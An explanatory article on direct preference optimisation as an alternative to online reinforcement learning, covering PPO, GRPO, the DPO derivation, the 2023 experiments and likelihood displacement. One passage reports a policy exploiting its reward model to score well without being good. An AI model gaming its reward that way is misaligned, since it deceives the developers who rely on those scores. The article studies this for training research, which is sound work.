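# Direct preference optimisation as an alternative to online reinforcement learning

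## Policies, rewards and training by online reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a language model on stored pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Developers use it in post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions, declines harmful requests or carries out tasks with software. The established method for that stage was online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new outputs during training, a scoring system rates them, and each round of ratings changes the model a little. DPO instead uses a fixed dataset and a loss function much like the one for training a classifier.

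DPO requires much less machinery than online reinforcement learning, but researchers still disagree about how much quality is lost. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last updated in November 2026, describes methods like DPO as far simpler to get working, but says that reinforcement learning continues to prevail. Assessing that judgement requires some knowledge of what the online loop computes and why it needs so many resources.

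### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model already has this form. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the prompt and the text so far as the situation, or state, and the next token (a word or a fragment of one) as the action. The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

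$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\;\cdots\;\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, $T$ is the number of tokens in the output, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before position $t$. Each token becomes part of the state for the next choice, so changing an early token can change everything after it.

Post-training normally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example outputs token by token. In Lambert's example, a model that has only been pretrained may respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions, about Germany and then Italy. After fine-tuning on questions paired with answers, it replies that the capital is Paris.

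Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write SFT and reinforcement learning in a common form that makes the difference between them easy to see. For both, the update to the parameters is an average of terms like this:

$$C\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The gradient is the direction that makes token $y_t$ more likely, and the coefficient $C$ sets how far to move. In SFT, $C$ equals 1 for every token of every example, so the model moves towards whatever the dataset contains and is never explicitly pushed away from anything. It also gets no signal about its own mistakes, because it didn't write any of the outputs. Reinforcement learning draws the outputs from the model itself and replaces the constant with a number that depends on how good the output was. That number can be negative.

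### Rewards and preference pairs

A reward is a number $r(x,y)$ for the quality of output $y$ to prompt $x$. Sometimes a program can compute it. For mathematics problems, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a checker that compares the model's final answer with a known solution and returns a binary score. No such checker exists for a request to write a condolence letter, so for requests like this developers train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score.

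Reward models are usually trained on comparisons. According to Wang and colleagues, labellers in the pipeline that OpenAI made standard typically ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs (nine responses make 36). Each preference pair contains a prompt, a chosen output $y_c$ and a rejected output $y_r$.

Getting from pairs to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that human choices reflect those strengths with some noise. In terms of rewards,

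$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 1 gives a 73% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring output. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Developers fit the reward model by minimising $-\log\sigma$ of the gap over all recorded pairs. A pair with a gap of 1 adds 0.31 to the loss if the reward model orders it correctly and 1.31 if it doesn't.

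Lambert points out that only the differences between scores matter in this model, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons can therefore establish that one answer is better than another, but not whether either is good. The derivation of the DPO loss relies on this property. Another limitation, noted by Wang and colleagues, is that the loss gives all pairs equal weight, so a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one.

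### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy trained against it for long enough will find outputs that score well without being good. Wang and colleagues describe an early experiment at Anthropic that showed this. The researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one reward model and evaluated them with the other. The two scores agreed at first but diverged at high reward, where the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the held-out one did. Larger reward models were more robust.

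The usual safeguard is a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model that developers normally take after SFT. Training then maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from that copy:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, take the outputs that the current policy produces, ask for each how many times more likely it is under the current policy than under the reference, and average the logarithms of those ratios:

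$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose only two answers are possible and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. If training shifts these probabilities to 90% and 10%, the new policy has a KL divergence of about 0.37 from the reference. If the favoured answer earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, the shift raises expected reward by 0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the KL penalty is about 0.04, much smaller than the gain in reward, so the shift improves the objective. With $\beta$ at 2, the penalty rises to about 0.74 and outweighs the gain.

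The divergence is asymmetric. Wang and colleagues explain that it becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to an output that the reference policy could never produce. Real language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so in practice the penalty is large but finite. The objective still favours shifting probability among outputs that the reference model could already produce.

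Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common as developers have moved from using reward models to basing rewards on checkable answers, and that many projects now switch it off. Wang and colleagues list OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Mistral's reasoning model Magistral among the systems trained without it.

### One step of the online loop

An online training step begins with a batch of prompts. The current policy generates one or more outputs for each prompt, and the reward model or checker scores them. The training program converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each output was than expected. It then adjusts the parameters to make outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The next step uses the adjusted policy, and a run may have thousands of steps. Generation and updating often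 happen on separate machines. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 graphics processors for updates and, in most of their runs, 8 more for generation, to which they periodically copied the new parameters.

The advantage takes the place of the coefficient $C$ above. Using the raw reward would also work on average, but the updates would be noisy. If all rewards lie between 5 and 6, every output in the batch gets a strong push upwards, and only small differences between the pushes distinguish better outputs from worse ones. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt, removes most of this noise. Lambert shows that the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged so long as the baseline does not depend on the action, because probabilities must sum to one and an equal push on every possible output therefore has no effect on average.

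Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the standard algorithm for this loop in the first years of chatbots. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to get several updates out of each batch of samples. The difficulty is that after one update the samples no longer come from the current policy, and the advantages computed from them grow stale. PPO tracks the ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ between an action's probability now and its probability when the policy produced it, and maximises

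$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once it has become 20% more likely than it was. A token with a negative advantage stops once it has become 20% less likely. The minimum ensures that clipping removes only further gains. If an update has moved a token in the wrong direction, the full correction still applies.

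Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robots, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, but −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint, because training on one of the robots ended far below the random policy. The networks were tiny compared with language models, so these results provide little evidence about chatbots, but they show the instability that clipping is meant to prevent.

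PPO also needs a baseline, which it gets from a value network, another large model trained alongside the policy. The value network predicts from any unfinished output how much reward is still to come. PPO compares these predictions before and after each token to give every token its own advantage. The extra model increases memory use. Wang and colleagues count four models that a PPO run must hold in memory at once: the policy, reference policy, reward model and value network.

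Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which appeared in 2024 and soon became the usual choice for training reasoning models, has no value network. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses the group itself as the baseline. The advantage of output $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

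With four rollouts (a rollout is one run of the policy) and a reward of 1 for success, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If only one of four rollouts succeeds, it gets a larger advantage than it would if two had succeeded. When all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, whether it was too easy or too hard. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the KL term then produces a gradient. It collected samples with nonzero advantages in a buffer and updated the model only once the buffer was full. Identical scores can waste many prompts. In one of their runs, Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip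 about half of the mathematics problems in each batch.

GRPO also assigns credit more coarsely than PPO. Every token of an output receives the same advantage, so if a correct solution includes a page spent on an approach that fails, that page gets as much credit as the rest.

### Tasks with many turns

So far, each episode has consisted of one prompt and one output. Lambert compares this with a bandit problem, in which a single choice is followed by a single reward. When an agent searches the web or repairs a program, something outside the model responds to each action, and that response affects what the agent can do next.

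The standard description is a Markov decision process. At turn $t$ the model is in a state $s_t$, which for a language model is generally the whole record so far. It takes an action $a_t$, such as a search query or a mouse click. The environment returns an observation (a page of results, an error message, a new screenshot), and the record with that observation added becomes the next state $s_{t+1}$. The full sequence from the first state to the last is a trajectory $\tau$, and its probability has two kinds of factor:

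$$p(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The term $\rho_0$ is the probability of the starting state, $\pi_\theta$ is the model's policy, and $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ describes how the environment responds. The environment's factor does not contain $\theta$, so it drops out of the gradient, and training directly adjusts only the probability of text that the model wrote. *CriticSearch* (2025), which trains agents that use a search engine, computes gradients on the reasoning, queries and final answers but not on the returned search results. The environment's factor still affects which states the model encounters. Nobody has a formula for how a website or a code repository will respond, so the online loop has to run the real environment or a simulation of it for every trajectory.

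That requirement makes rollouts slow. Turns happen in sequence, each waits for the environment, and a batch may have to wait for its longest rollout.

The reward also tends to come only once, at the end of an attempt. In *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to play Minecraft from screen images. In the multi-turn stage, the reward for a trajectory was 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, minus a small penalty for each token the model generated. A single reward like this applies to every decision in the trajectory, so it cannot distinguish the step that ruined an attempt from the sensible steps around it.

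Lambert explains that sparse rewards make gradients noisy because most samples score either zero or one. Groups in which every attempt gets the same reward also become more common. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, a group of four rollouts will contain no successes 81% of the time, and a group of sixteen will contain none 44% of the time. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO had notable limitations on multi-turn tasks and that PPO was more robust. They then changed PPO to treat a whole turn, rather than a single token, as the action, and reported good results on a simulated web shop and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

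Outside services can also fail for reasons unrelated to the policy. He and colleagues mention a function for reading web pages that runs into a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to block automated visitors. A trajectory that ends there scores zero, and the update then makes even the good actions in it less likely.

### Online or offline, on-policy or off-policy

The literature on DPO uses two distinctions that writers often confuse. Training is online if new outputs keep arriving during training, and offline if the dataset stays as it was at the start. Outputs are on-policy if they come from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from anything else, such as a human, another model or an older version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the terms in much the same way.

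Lanchantin and colleagues vary the number of updates, $s$, between refreshes of the generating model. At $s=1$, every update uses outputs from the latest parameters, which is online training. When $s$ is infinite, the developers generate all the outputs before training begins, which is offline training. They call the values they tried in between (5, 10 and 100) semi-online.

Online training is usually on-policy and offline training is usually off-policy, but there are exceptions. Deep Q-networks, an older algorithm for video games, are online because they keep playing during training, but they learn largely from stored moves made by earlier versions of the policy. Conversely, a developer can sample a whole dataset from a model and then train the same model on it offline. The data are on-policy at the first update but become less so with each later update, because the model changes while the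 dataset stays fixed.

The boundary is not sharp within online training either. PPO makes several updates on each batch, so every update after the first uses data from a slightly older version of the policy, though Wang and colleagues still class PPO as on-policy. They also report that in Magistral's training system, the machines that generate outputs receive new parameters mid-generation, so one answer can contain tokens from more than one version of the policy.

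The original form of DPO is offline and typically uses off-policy data. The loss requires neither, because, as Lanchantin and colleagues observe, it does not depend on how the outputs were generated.

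## How the DPO loss replaces the reinforcement learning loop

PPO uses repeated sampling to approximately maximise expected reward minus the KL penalty, but researchers had long known a one-line exact solution to this problem. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged that solution to find the reward for which a given policy is optimal. They could then train the policy with the loss that developers normally use to fit a reward model.

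### From the objective to the loss

Take one prompt $x$ and a fixed reward. Writing out the KL divergence puts the whole objective inside a single average over the policy's outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation. The reward then moves inside the logarithm, where it becomes a factor on the reference probability:

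$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\Big]$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution. It gives every output a positive number, but the numbers do not add up to one. Dividing each of them by their total, the partition function $Z(x)$, corrects this:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

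The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, only the divergence matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

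In the earlier example with two equally likely answers and rewards of 1 and 0, setting $\beta$ to 2 multiplies the better answer's probability by 1.65, and rescaling gives 62% and 38%. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so the better answer gets nearly all the probability.

This step assumes that the reference policy gives every output a nonzero probability, and that the trained policy can represent any distribution. It also treats a whole output as one action with one reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and Park, 2024) notes that reinforcement learning normally treats each token as an action instead, and gives a second derivation at the token level.

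Knowing $\pi^*$ does not make it usable, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different outputs of 100 tokens. Rafailov and Sharma's team avoided the sum by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

This is algebra and needs no new assumption. The first term is the implicit reward. For any policy $\pi_\theta$ it is

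$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big]$$

and it is positive if the output has become more likely than it was under the reference policy, negative if it has become less likely.

Only reward differences matter in the Bradley-Terry model, and both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and the subtraction removes it:

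$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\Big)$$

The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the two outputs share a prompt. The second assumption needs more care when the outputs are trajectories through different states.

Nobody has $\pi^*$, so the last step puts the trainable policy in its place and adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The result is the DPO loss, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal D$:

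$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss recovers the optimal policy $\pi^*$ only if the comparisons are numerous and varied enough to determine it, the network can represent it, and training converges to it.

Under the ideal assumptions, expressing the reward through a policy loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues group rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Rewards in the same group predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, and exactly one member of each group has the form of an implicit reward. In the two-answer example with $\beta$ at 2, the rewards 1 and 0 become implicit rewards of 0.44 and −0.56, which still differ by 1.

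### What one update does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against this gradient, so the difference in the second bracket makes the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely. The weight, between 0 and 1, is the probability under the current implicit reward that the rejected output is the better one. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks badly therefore have a strong effect on the update, and pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost none.

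For every token of the chosen output, DPO sets the coefficient $C$ from the comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning to $\beta$ times the weight. For every token of the rejected output, it sets $C$ to the negative of that value. DPO therefore provides the negative signal that SFT lacks, without needing to sample and score new outputs.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero. If training raises the chosen output's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected output's by 3, the chosen output becomes about 7 times as likely as before and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The table shows this pair and two other cases for comparison. The margin is the chosen output's implicit reward minus the rejected output's.

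| Change in log-probability | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start of training) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Chosen +2, rejected −3 | 0.2 and −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| Chosen +8, rejected −12 | 0.8 and −1.2 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| Chosen −2, rejected +3 | −0.2 and 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.62 |

With a larger $\beta$, the same change in the policy produces a larger margin. At 0.5, the changes in the second row would give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of 0.08, so the pair's influence on the policy would fade much sooner. This is how $\beta$ limits drift even though the loss contains no KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. The DPO loss compares the two policies only on outputs in the dataset, whereas the penalty in the online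 loop averages over the current policy's outputs.

The weight also matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, a simpler loss that raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight. On summarisation, the resulting model wrote a word or two about the post and then repeated "when" for several lines. They attribute this to the unlimited push on rejected outputs, since a log-probability can fall indefinitely and the loss never reduces the push.

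The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it does not determine either output's probability. In one case of likelihood displacement, the chosen output's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected output's falls by 6, which again gives a margin of 0.5.

The margin also measures change from the reference policy, so it can be positive even when the policy still gives the rejected output a higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose the reference policy gave the rejected output a log-probability 8 higher than the chosen one. The changes in the second row reduce this difference to 3, which lowers the loss, but the model is still about 20 times as likely to produce the rejected output as the chosen one. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such cases to argue that the derivation relies on an unstated assumption that the optimal policy ranks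 every chosen output above its rejected partner, and that DPO and reinforcement learning have different goals when this assumption fails.

The observation about the loss is correct, but the conclusion goes too far. The algebra above doesn't use the policy's ranking of the outputs. At the optimum of the original objective, the log-probability gap between two outputs equals the reference policy's gap plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. With a reward difference of 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimum moves the gap by 10, which is too little to reverse a reference policy that favours the worse output by 12. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning would also end with the worse output ahead. They do identify a practical risk. The gradient on a pair shrinks as the margin grows, so training may stop while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

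### What leaves the pipeline and what stays

DPO is usually compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a reward model on people's comparisons of responses and then uses online reinforcement learning to train the language model against that reward model.

| Part | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The current policy generates them throughout training | Someone generated them beforehand |
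| Preference labels | Train the reward model | Train the policy directly |
| Reward model | A separate network | None; two log-probabilities give the implicit reward |
| Value network | A separate network | None |
| Reference policy | Sets the KL penalty | Appears in the loss |

A DPO run needs two models in memory, where PPO needs four. The reference policy and the outputs never change, so a developer can also compute the reference log-probabilities once, store them and keep only one model in memory. Rafailov and colleagues' published code for the loss is a few lines long. It takes four log-probabilities for each pair, subtracts them, multiplies the result by $\beta$ and applies the log-sigmoid. Their default settings were a $\beta$ of 0.1, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

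DPO still depends on sampling, because some person or model had to write the outputs in every pair. In the original recipe, the reference policy generates two answers to each prompt and people label them. Rafailov and colleagues expected most developers to reuse public datasets instead, often without access to the model that generated the answers. In that case, they recommend first fine-tuning a model on the chosen outputs and using it as the reference policy, so that the answers in the dataset are at least plausible under it.

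Writers often call DPO stable, which here means only that the pairs and labels stay the same throughout training, the loss is an ordinary supervised one, and no update relies on a reward estimated from fresh samples. A bad update therefore cannot change the data that later updates learn from, as it does in the online loop, where the model trains on its own new outputs.

Rafailov and colleagues also note that the online objective contains a term corresponding to $\log Z(x)$. Leaving it out does not change the best policy but can make the gradient very noisy, so developers train a value network or subtract the score of a human-written answer. DPO needs neither because the term cancels in its loss. This does not guarantee good behaviour on outputs unlike those in the dataset. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, class DPO as offline reinforcement learning without exploration.

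### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, sentiment, the model received the first two to eight tokens of a film review and had to continue it positively. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure success exactly. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier to label the six pairs in each set of four. They then made 22 training runs with various methods and settings, recording the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy every 100 steps.

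DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat PPO whether PPO used a learned reward model or the classifier itself, which was the true reward. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, attribute DPO's lead to a weak reward model, which began as GPT-2-large and trained for only three epochs. That may explain part of the gap, but not why PPO lost with the true reward. PPO must also have optimised poorly in these runs, either because of its settings or because the task suited DPO.

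The summarisation experiment used Reddit posts and an existing dataset of human preferences between summaries. PPO and DPO both started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. PPO's results fell much more steeply than DPO's as the temperature rose. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons against the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

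Human judges also preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's, 58% of the time with 272 respondents. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when told to consider conciseness as well as quality, but only 47% of the time when told simply to pick the better summary. The researchers adopted the first prompt because its results were closer to people's. Two people agreed on 65% of these comparisons, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence about any single summary.

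The dialogue test used Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, and Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations, each ending in a preferred and a rejected reply. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the preferred ones in the test set, again with GPT-4 as judge. It roughly matched a compute-heavy alternative that generates 128 replies and returns the one with the highest reward-model score. The test included no working PPO run. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B, so they treated the best of 128 as a rough stand-in for PPO.

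The direct evidence against PPO came from two tasks with short outputs. The experiments did not test checkable reasoning or tool use, and the 2023 DPO paper left larger models to future work. In early 2023, RLHF attracted much of the interest in post-training. Lambert now counts preference training as one of three main post-training methods, alongside SFT and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and associates it chiefly with style and other subtle preferences.

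### Why equal optima do not mean equal results

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy if optimisation is exact, the reward model can express the same rewards as the policy does implicitly, and the network can represent the best DPO policy. The online loop then has no advantage in principle. Its new outputs add no human judgements, because their scores come from a reward model trained on the same preference pairs as DPO.

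Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO, given unlimited data, when the policy network, the reward model or both are too limited. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network cannot represent $\pi^*$, RLHF still finds the best policy the network can represent, while DPO may not. This is because reinforcement learning maximises the objective directly, whereas DPO minimises errors in predicting labels. When no setting of the parameters predicts every label correctly, the setting with the fewest errors may not give the highest reward. If the policy network is adequate but the reward model is not, DPO does at least as well as RLHF because it does not use the faulty rewards. When both are inadequate, either method can do better.

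Experiments on GPT-2-large with a dataset about safe answers tested these predictions by comparing RLHF with a version of DPO that draws new samples. RLHF performed better when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen and the reward model was perfect. DPO performed better when the whole policy was trained but only the last layers of the reward model were.

Real language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so the closed-form step never holds exactly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then fits the closest reward the network can express, and that which reward is closest depends on how often the dataset compares each pair of answers. Two developers with identical labellers could therefore end up with different policies if their datasets compare the same pairs in different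 proportions.

When data is limited, the two methods can give different results even if both networks are adequate. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy has to express the same preference one token at a time, so the right probability for an early token depends on how the reference policy would continue from there. Shi and colleagues argue that this makes the policy's target more complicated than the reward. They construct a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, the error of a reward model that exploits this sparsity shrinks like $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks like $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are about 345 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

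That result requires an estimator that searches over small sets of features, which is generally impractical. The bound for a practical substitute shrinks only with the square root of $n$, too slowly to prove an advantage at the sample sizes where the lower limit on DPO's error applies. In experiments with between 1,000 and 9,000 training pairs, however, ordinary reward learning overtook DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell, which gives the result some support. Xiao and Zhu call DPO generally more sample-efficient, but they count the outputs that a model must generate during training, whereas Shi and colleagues count human comparisons.

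Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online DPO under conditions designed to remove the performance gap between them. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting checkpoint, preference pairs, DPO loss and settings. The offline version learned from the original pairs. For the online version, the current policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the original pairs ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. The online version did clearly better, with GPT-4o as judge, and a round of online DPO improved even a model that had already finished offline DPO.

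The researchers' explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. Online training first learns a simple reward model, then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas offline DPO searches all policies. On held-out pairs, an ordinary reward model predicted preferences better than one built from a sum of token log-probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. The researchers consider this the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, but do not claim to have ruled out every other cause.

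## How training on fixed pairs goes wrong, and the variants that correct it

A DPO run can keep lowering its loss while the model gets worse. Researchers have found several separate causes and proposed a modified loss for nearly every one. The evidence for these causes is generally stronger than the evidence that any one modification produces a better model.

### Likelihood displacement

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs. A labeller has compared two of them, and the third is not in the dataset. The table shows the reference policy and two policies that training might reach, with $\beta = 1$.

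| | Chosen | Rejected | Unlabelled | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.095 | 0.86 |
| Policy B | 0.727 | 0.073 | 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.31 |

Both policies make the chosen output ten times as likely as the rejected one, and the loss depends only on that ratio. Policy B is what a developer would hope for. Policy A produces the chosen output half as often as before training, and 78% of the time it produces a third output that nobody has judged. Online training would distinguish the two policies, because the KL penalty is nearly three times as large for policy A, and a reward model or checker would score the third output as soon as the policy began to produce it.

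Policy A is mathematically sound. Its implicit rewards are −0.69 for the chosen output and 1.36 for the unlabelled one, so it is the optimal policy if the unlabelled output's true reward is about 2 higher, but the comparison provides no evidence for or against that.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named likelihood displacement and showed how harmful it can be. They trained small models on a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When "Yes" was the chosen answer and "No" the rejected one, Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". But when "No" was chosen over "Never", OLMo-1B's probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

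In their explanation, a language model picks its next token by comparing an internal vector, the hidden state, with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. A DPO update on a one-token pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Every other token gains or loses probability depending on how closely its own vector aligns with that direction.

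If the vectors had a single component measuring agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, subtracting "Never" from "No" would leave 1, a push towards agreement. This would raise "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it would raise "Yes" more than either. Real vectors have thousands of components, but the same cancellation occurs. Two similar answers share most of their meaning, so subtracting one from the other removes it, and what is left may point in an unwanted direction.

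For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden states. If $H_c$ is the sum of the hidden states over the tokens of the chosen output and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected output, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

One experiment trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, selecting each group by its score. The chosen outputs' log-probability fell further as the score increased, but rose in the groups with low scores. The number of edits separating the chosen and rejected outputs did not predict the fall.

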